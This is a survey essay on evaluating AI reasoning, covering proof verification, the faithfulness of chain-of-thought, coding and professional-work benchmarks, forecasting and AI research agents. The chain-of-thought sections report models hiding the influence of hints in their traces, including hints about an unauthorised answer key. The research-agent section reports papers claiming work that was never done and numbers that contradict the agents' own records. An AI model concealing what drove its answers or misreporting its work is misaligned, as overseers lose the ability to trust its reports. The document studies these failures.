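Much research mathematics is still hard to translate because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, propose keeping the structure of a formal proof but writing it in ordinary language. Their method has four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of short blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, as well as which other blocks it uses. Circular dependencies are not allowed.
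2. The model checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it uses are correct.
3. The model reviews the reported errors and reaches a verdict, ignoring minor ones if the user wants it to.
4. The whole process can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one olympiad solution, an early block showed that a set S could not contain both a number d and −d. A later block treated this as proof that all the non-zero numbers in S had the same sign. This does not follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but contains numbers of both signs. The mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but the method caught it because the early result appears next to the argument that misuses it.

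Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on First Proof's solutions, using the referees' reports as the answer key. They discarded one system's solutions because each contained many errors. From the rest, they kept only those that the referees had unanimously judged either essentially flawless or in need of major revisions. This left 16 proofs, of which three were correct and 13 contained a total of 24 distinct errors. GPT-5.5 then looked for the errors in either the rewritten blocks or the original proof.

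| Method, single run | Share of known errors found (recall) | Share of reported errors that were real (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-formalization | 66% | 77% |
| Reading the original proof | 54% | 76% |

Repeated runs raised the new method's recall to 71% but hardly changed the other method's. On a single run, the new method found about three more of the 24 errors than the other did, which is too small a difference to be convincing on its own. The set's three correct proofs are far too few to show how often the method rejects sound work. The set also contains only proofs on which the referees agreed, so it leaves out the borderline cases that are hardest to grade.

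Larger tests with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, give pseudo-formalization more support. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, it found more of the known errors than direct reading did and raised fewer false alarms. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors. On 200 competition proofs, both found about 90% of the faulty steps, but pseudo-formalization raised 28% fewer false alarms. Its recall improved more on the long papers than on the competition proofs, which fits the idea that short blocks are easier to check. Unlike Lean, the method depends on a language model to judge each block, so it can reduce errors but not rule them out.

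### Correctness and understanding

In August, Tao warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain. Three months later, the Riemann hypothesis had such a proof. Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. A prose draft written with Claude had run to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

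Many mathematicians think such a proof does not achieve their main goal, which is understanding. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter about AI. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) quotes the letter as calling problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. Tao's essay explains that the proxy used to work because solving a hard problem usually meant developing a new technique, which other people then learned, taught and applied elsewhere. If a model can solve the problem without this, the number of solved problems no longer shows how much mathematicians have learned.

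Tao also argues that polished writing can make a proof harder to learn from. Human authors tend to slow down, apologise or add an extra lemma where they struggled, so readers can see where to concentrate. Models often present routine and difficult steps as if they were equally easy.

Li and colleagues looked for a more measurable difference by having three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. They compared each proof's citations with those in a standard English edition. Definitions and axioms made up about 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's citations, compared with 13% in the human proofs. Telling another model, GPT-6 Astra, to prefer established propositions made almost no difference. Li and colleagues describe the models' style as "building from the ground up" and suggest that it makes proofs harder to read.

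Part of the contrast probably arises because the models had to list everything they used, while the human text often leaves definitions and axioms implicit. About 68% of Claude Opus 4.6's proofs followed the same logical path as the human ones and differed only in how finely they cited their sources. The models also cited propositions from further back, which the listing requirement explains less easily. But the study used only one human text for comparison, and it did not test whether readers found the models' proofs harder to follow.

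Langley, a software engineer, takes nearly the opposite view, that once the statement is correct, all that matters, at least in theory, is that a proof exists, not what it contains. Langley makes exceptions for proofs that somebody will have to update when the program changes and for proofs too complicated for the checker to handle. This view makes good sense for software, because users who want a program not to crash don't benefit from an elegant explanation of why it doesn't.

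According to Maier, thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they no longer depend on an unproved assumption, whether or not anyone understands the proof. Understanding matters more to people who want to use the proof's ideas elsewhere, for instance on the many related functions it does not cover.

People can come to understand an AI's proof after it appears. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had already made sense of an AI proof of a weaker result by October. For the full hypothesis, Rubinstein has been writing a guide with several models' help. The version of 22 November has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

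## Whether a written trace shows how the answer was reached

A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid without showing how the model found it. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and looks like the working behind it, but grading the trace measures the model's reasoning only if the trace is faithful to what led the model to its answer.

A trace can fail to show how the answer was reached because it leaves out something that influenced the answer, such as a note in the prompt that gives the answer away, or because it includes steps that had no effect. Every step in such a trace may still be valid.

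### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a trace leaves out something that influenced the answer by planting the influence themselves. In 2025, Chen and co-authors at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and repeats the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download.

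Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then answered each question again several times, each time with a different hint pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong option. If the model switched to that option, another language model judged from the trace whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| What the hint said about the wrong option | Switches to that option | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
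|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found it through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly better.

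These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. A trace that mentions the professor and then argues for the option on other grounds would pass the keyword search, but the judge might not count it as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible updates to the model.

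Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. When Young only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, models switched to it in about 3% of runs. With the hint about an earlier conversation, models switched in only 11% of runs, so a fair number of those switches could be ordinary variation, with no influence to acknowledge in the trace.

A trace that omits a hint is incomplete, but its steps can still be valid. Young's hints pointed to wrong options, so a trace that argued for one of those options probably contained a mistake that a grader could find. A hint towards the right answer could influence a model just as much and leave a trace with no mistakes.

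### Asking a comparison both ways round

Planted hints are artificial, and models may behave differently without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unstated influences in ordinary questions. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as the release dates of two films, then swapped the two and asked again. The right answer is yes to one version and no to the other.

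One pair of questions compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly said no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it also said no, wrongly, in 126 of 200 attempts, often arguing that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might seem reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that something unstated affected the answers, perhaps a tendency to say no to this type of question.

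The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten attempts at each question. The team counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors were in the direction of the model's bias for that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
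| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with brief extended thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rates may reflect ambiguous questions rather than unfaithfulness. In an earlier version of the study, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, and they fell after the team removed more of the ambiguous questions. A manual check suggests that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, which is higher than the unfaithfulness rate of any of the last four models in the table. For example, sources disagree on whether the city of Mérida covers 27 or 59 square kilometres, so a model could defend either answer about its size.

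Ambiguity cannot explain a rate of 13%, but Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in recall might explain part of it, since rewording a question can change which facts a model retrieves. They found that the facts stayed consistent and only the argument changed in a median of 18% of each model's unfaithful pairs. Those pairs are the clearest evidence of an unstated bias.

The team also examined correct answers to Putnam competition problems. One problem was to find every n for which there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. In a separate chat, the same model judged this step invalid.

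Arcuschin and colleagues count such shortcuts as unfaithful because the trace presents a guess as a deduction. The claim to have examined the constraints is misleading, but the rest of the trace could still accurately record that the model tried one case and guessed. A grader can mark the solution down for its missing argument without deciding whether the trace is faithful.

### Changing a step

Researchers can test whether a step affects the answer by altering the step and checking whether the answer changes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. They then repeated the test with a mistake in the beginning, such as 42 + 14 = 54. Each model attempted 100 problems.

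| Model | Accuracy after a correct start | Accuracy after an arithmetic mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

GPT-4o-mini used the mistaken 54 in its later steps and reached a wrong answer. Given a different mistake, Gemini 3 Flash labelled it a typo and recalculated, while Mistral Large recalculated without mentioning the error. Leaving out steps lowered average accuracy by only about two points, and adding irrelevant remarks hardly affected it.

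If altering a step changes the answer, that is good evidence that the model used the step. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the step or, as Gemini did, read and corrected it. If every unchanged answer were counted as an ignored step, the strongest models here would be rated as having the least faithful traces. The solutions also came from the dataset, so the experiment shows how models treat steps they are given, which may differ from how they use their own.

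Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, worked with models' own traces and left no room for later corrections. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, asked for the final answer immediately afterwards, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too, because a step may matter only when the others are unreliable. The score is the average size of the two changes:

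score = ½ × (change with earlier steps intact + change with earlier steps altered)

Here is an invented example, with the probability of the original answer in each case.

| | Step intact | Step altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.40), or about 0.2. The model hardly needs this step when the earlier ones are right, but relies on it when they are wrong.

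Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. They have since updated the study with models from 2026. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

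A step that can be removed without changing the answer may still be correct, and a grader may be right to credit it. Long traces often repeat information, so removing any one statement of it does no harm. A check that finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged, whether a person or a model does the checking. But when the researchers altered earlier numbers and left a correct check in the trace, the model sometimes gave the wrong answer despite the check.

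### Restarting from each step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step in a trace without altering any text. They cut the trace off after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and recorded the share of completions that reached the original answer. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in that share when the step is added.

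In one geometry problem, two steps began with nearly the same words and suggested there might be an error. The first had no effect, but the second uncovered a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

For Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the share by more than ten percentage points. The other steps may still have mattered, because the model goes on reasoning after each restart and can redo a missing step. If someone cut the egg trace just before 3 × 12 = 36, nearly every continuation would begin by working out the 36, so the step would have an advantage of about zero even though the solution needs it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step can score zero.

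The same point weakens one of their conclusions. They found that larger models and reasoning modes helped mainly by raising the success rate from the first step onwards, and inferred that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But a high success rate at the first step shows only that the model usually reaches the right answer after it has done the rest of its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues required an immediate answer, which is a better test of whether the model already has one.

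Du and colleagues also asked language models to read traces and rate how much each step mattered. Even the best model scored far below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on traces with right ones. They did not test human readers, and the traces came from small models. The result is still a reason to doubt graders who score a step's utility just by reading it.

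Another experiment, by Du and colleagues, connects the two kinds of failure. They had a small reasoning model judge who was in the wrong in 100 stories about personal conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step with a clear effect on the answer, compared with only 15% when the prompt included a hint about the answer. The hint had largely fixed the answer before the trace began, whether or not the trace mentioned the hint.

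### Training on irrelevant traces

Models usually do better when they write a trace first. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the content of the trace causes the improvement. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces were records of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Every line had an exact meaning, so a program could check whether a model's trace was valid.

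Models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. Other models were trained on traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace had nothing to do with its problem. They performed about as well as the models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy but did not consistently make the traces more valid.

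Even symbols with no content can help a model reach an answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace.

These experiments show that a trace can improve answers without meaning what it appears to mean. They are weak evidence that large models' traces work this way, because the maze models were trained on one narrow task and not on ordinary language. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, small changes to some steps had a large effect on the answer, so at least some of the trace's content matters.

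### What the traces mean

Subbarao Kambhampati leads the group that ran the maze experiments. In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that reading traces as reasoning creates false confidence in the answers. Their claim covers only the raw text that a model produces before its answer, not explanations written afterwards, calls to outside tools, or research into how the text helps the model. They object that a trace often fails to lead logically to the answer, not that it is unlike human thought.

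Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the text may work like mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. The maze and dot experiments fit this idea. Du and colleagues' results fit it less well, because steps that expressed uncertainty were among those most likely to affect the outcome in correct responses. Words such as "wait" may therefore affect the outcome, but this does not show that they describe anything happening inside the model.

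Nwadike and colleagues agree that traces can be unfaithful, but they conclude that researchers should make faithfulness and step validity the main targets of evaluation and measure them separately. They also cite work suggesting that hint tests are too strict, since a hint can influence the answer through the written steps even if the trace never mentions it.

Both groups reject the assumption that a trace records the model's reasoning, but they disagree about whether it is sensible to try to make it do so. Kambhampati calls taking the meaning of traces seriously a "rabbit hole", while Nwadike and colleagues point to training methods that make answers depend more on the written steps. Ordinary training may work against these methods, because it usually rewards only the answer. Young reports that when Chen and co-authors used answer-only rewards to make models exploit hints more often, the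 traces mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses the critical papers of 2025 in general. He objected specifically that the models in *The Illusion of Thinking* are obsolete, and the same objection applies to much of the evidence here. Stronger models gave far fewer contradictory answers to reversed comparisons and recovered better from planted mistakes. But decorative steps were still common in open-weight models from 2026, and larger models did not clearly do better on the hint tests.

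Outsiders cannot check whether the traces of the leading closed models show how they reached their answers, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces. When Quanta asked about OpenAI's proof on the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, Bubeck replied that the company had released the chain of thought. But the magazine reported that the released text was a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

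Melanie Mitchell thinks the importance of knowing how a system reached its answer depends on what the system is used for. Biologists rely on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, without knowing how it arrives at its predictions. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things", including in fields where nobody can easily verify the answer. The dispute matters most in practice in those fields, since a user who can check the answer does not need to rely on the trace.

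### Grading the solution as a product

A model's final answer is often an even poorer record of how the answer was reached than the trace. In Young's study, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but keywords are a crude measure, and a written solution normally leaves out much of how the writer reached it.

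Expert grading of solutions is still valid even if a written trace does not show how the model reached its answer. First Proof's referees judged whether each proof established its theorem, which does not depend on whether the model first guessed the result, remembered a similar argument or tried fifty approaches.

A grade for the trace itself is harder to use. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using traces to discount unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones. A visible error is a reason to distrust the answer, but a trace with no errors may omit what actually influenced the answer. Even when an expert grades the written steps highly, researchers need evidence from an experiment on those steps to claim that the model used them to reach its answer.

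## Performance on downstream tasks

Someone who wants a working program or an accurate forecast may not care how the model arrived at it. Researchers in language processing have long distinguished between intrinsic evaluation, which judges a system's output in its own right, and extrinsic evaluation, which judges how much the output helps with another task. For a program that labels the grammar of sentences, an intrinsic test compares its labels with a linguist's, while an extrinsic test measures whether a translation system works better with the labels than without them. The program could disagree with the linguist quite often and still improve the translations if most of its errors don't affect them.

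Downstream tasks are the extrinsic test of a reasoning model. Success on a task is evidence of good reasoning only if it requires reasoning and the result depends more on the model than on its tools or user. Someone must also decide what counts as success, which is seldom easy.

### Software that passes its tests

SWE-bench (2023) tests models on real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a public bug report or feature request, called an issue, that a programmer later resolved by changing the code. The model receives the issue and the code from before that change, and writes its own change, called a patch. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and check whether the patch resolves the issue, while the rest pass on the old code and check whether the patch broke anything else. A patch succeeds only if it passes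 every test.

In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in AI coding. The company stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

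Most of the faults were tests that rejected correct patches. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once. The model is given the description of only one, but the tests cover all three.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If they were all impossible, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case its reasoning trace included a detail from a later version of the software, a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the issue did not clearly specify. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some original fixes from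 memory. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore reflect more exposure to the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The recommendation lasted five months, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI did not publish which tasks it had judged faulty, so others cannot exclude those tasks and recalculate the scores.

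### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, want code that passes tests, is readable and fits the rest of the project. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined 296 patches by five models. It asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review patches as they would in real life, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

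The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that 100% means the maintainers approved a model's patches as often as the human ones. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and about half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

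The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches, so the true approval rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, but this could be as low as 42% or as high as 62%. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty. It is still too small to explain the gap, since the difference was 35 points without any adjustment.

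The models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer's comments, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

FrontierCode is a benchmark designed to incorporate maintainers' judgement. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers write the tasks for their own projects and spend more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers list criteria for judging patches to each task and mark some as blockers, meaning they would not accept a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

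Programs check some criteria and language models check others. One check runs the model's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes with the bug still present doesn't detect it. Another uses a language model to adapt the maintainer's tests to the names in the patch, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem.

One task requires a single function that prints all the program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, but if someone later sends warnings to a different place, most of this one will still go to the old place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

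Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether a model told about a bug in one place finds the same bug in another.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
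| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A patch with no blocking fault can still lose marks for style, so the score is not the share of patches that a maintainer would accept. The share without a blocking fault is at least as high as the score and probably higher.

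The weak point is that outsiders have to trust Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, because it keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page in a directory of benchmarks, labels that version "Not enough info". The criteria are also one maintainer's opinion, fixed in advance, and METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted.

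### Paid professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, extends the idea to 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals supply tasks from their own work, along with the necessary files. Each task requires a finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Another expert in the same occupation then compares the model's product with a professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

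Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons on a set of 220 tasks. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Both figures are now old. With 220 tasks, the choice of tasks alone could move a score near 50% by up to seven points in either direction.

A win means that an expert preferred the product, perhaps for its layout as much as its reasoning. The winning product may still not be good enough to use, since both products could be poor. The tasks also state exactly what the client wants and allow one attempt, while much professional work consists of finding out what the client wants.

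Expert comparisons are slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two experts. Random disagreement at this level matters little over hundreds of comparisons, but a shared preference for longer documents, for example, would not average out. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, uses a model grader for its own version of GDPval, which compares models with each other and turns the results into ratings like Arena's. These ratings show which model does better work, but not whether any of it matches a professional's. METR suspects that this version, like SWE-bench, can overstate how useful models are in practice. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that GDPval and three similar benchmarks did not form a distinct statistical group, so it is also unclear how much such tests add to academic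 ones.

### Forecasts that events settle

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, without an answer key or a panel of experts. If models make their forecasts before the events, the answers cannot be in their training data. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

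Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. Forecaster A gives exactly that figure, while forecaster B is overconfident and gives 90%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| B: 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

A is the better forecaster, but B has a 70% chance of scoring better on any one question. After ten independent questions of this kind, A has only a 62% chance of being ahead. A's expected lead would take about 80 questions to become statistically significant. Real contests need even more if several questions depend on the same election or war, because one surprise then settles all of them.

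*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had won this contest before, which the forecasting website Metaculus runs for people and machines. The result is good evidence that the best systems can compete with strong human forecasters, but weaker evidence that they are better. Winning a large contest usually takes luck as well as skill, and bold forecasts like B's improve the chance of coming first even when they lower the average result.

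A comparison between teams depends less on one entrant's luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions that Metaculus asked between May and August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale, which was a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. There were too few questions to rule out a small real difference between the teams, but the fall from 20 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

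An accurate forecast is little evidence of good reasoning. A forecaster who always predicts that things will stay the same will often be right, and a bot that looks up the odds on a betting market can copy other people's reasoning. Forecasts also can't be scored until the outcome is known. If the question is about the end of the year, the developer may have replaced the model by then.

### Research without scientific reasoning

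A research result can look finished even when the work behind it is faulty. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examines both the results and the process in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields. The study used three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each as an agent, meaning that the model could repeatedly use tools and read their output.

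In one task, the agent has to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution. It can add reagents, heat the sample or hold it in a flame, and it sees whether the colour changes or a solid forms. The sample is limited, so it has to choose experiments that tell the remaining possibilities apart. On the hardest version, the best combination of model and software scored below 60%. Agents did much better on tasks with a known procedure, such as setting up a simulation of molecules.

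To study the process, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and mark how they were connected. Human annotators agreed with 95.7% of its labels on 25 traces.

| What the trace contained | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent collected and then did not use | 68% |
| A hypothesis that it never tested | 53% |
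| A belief that it revised because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scoring only the outcome cannot detect these failures, and that such agents' results are therefore not properly justified. The figures give this some support, but unused evidence was most common (82%) on the routine procedures, where agents did best, and least common (60%) on the tasks that required testing hypotheses. Many of the unused results may have been routine messages that needed no response. Traces can also omit things that influenced the answer, so evidence that does not reappear in a trace may still have had an effect. Two of the three models were also already old when the study appeared.

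*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested newer models on whole research projects. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each project, nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a full statement of what the follow-up had to achieve, with no time limit. Each agent wrote a paper on every project, 135 in all, and submitted its code and records.

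The team checked 135 papers for integrity, completeness and sufficiency. Integrity requires, for example, that the numbers in the paper match the records. A complete paper comes with all the files the task asked for, and a sufficient one meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up. 114 papers failed on integrity, only one was complete, and none was sufficient. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done.

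The newest models did far better than the others on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed for 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol for six and Claude Opus 5.5 for four. The other six agents never passed.

The marking was very strict, since failing one of the many criteria was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra met 83.6% of the criteria for completeness and sufficiency but produced no sufficient paper. If a paper had needed to meet only 90% of the criteria, four of its 15 papers would have been sufficient and eight complete. Some of the failures were in record-keeping, such as the lack of a dated plan. Human researchers might well fail some of these criteria too.

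GPT-6 Astra, the best-scoring model, was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. The scientists had edited and approved the criteria, which left less room for bias. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later analysis of the same papers, notes that the judge also had to justify each verdict and cite evidence for it. Bias towards its own papers could have inflated GPT-6 Astra's lead, but it would hardly explain why so many of the other agents' papers contradicted their own records.

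Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the runs to see how the faults arose. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, had planned to run each experiment in a set in two versions, but its program scheduled four of them in only one. It then built a checklist from the program instead of the plan, so the checklist showed 41 of 41 experiments as complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews. Someone reading only the agent's paper could not have discovered that the four versions were missing.

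Agents can do much better when the goal is a number that a program can measure. FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, removes the main contribution from the code of 48 published computer science papers, and an agent must write a replacement that performs better than the original. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28. About half of the projects in *Into the Unknown* had no such target, and the agent first had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

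### People who use a model

In many applications, the model's answer is only an input to somebody's decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) examined this in a randomised study of medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of someone falling ill and asked what the person might have and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

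| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The control group did at least as well as the participants who used a model, and was better at naming conditions. This was partly because participants left out important symptoms when describing the case to the model. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations, well below their rate when given the full description. Participants then often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions or to include it in their answer. Information was therefore lost in both directions, which a test of the model alone would have missed. The researchers also had a language model play the patient, but these simulated patients did better than the real participants and were a poor guide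 to how people would do.

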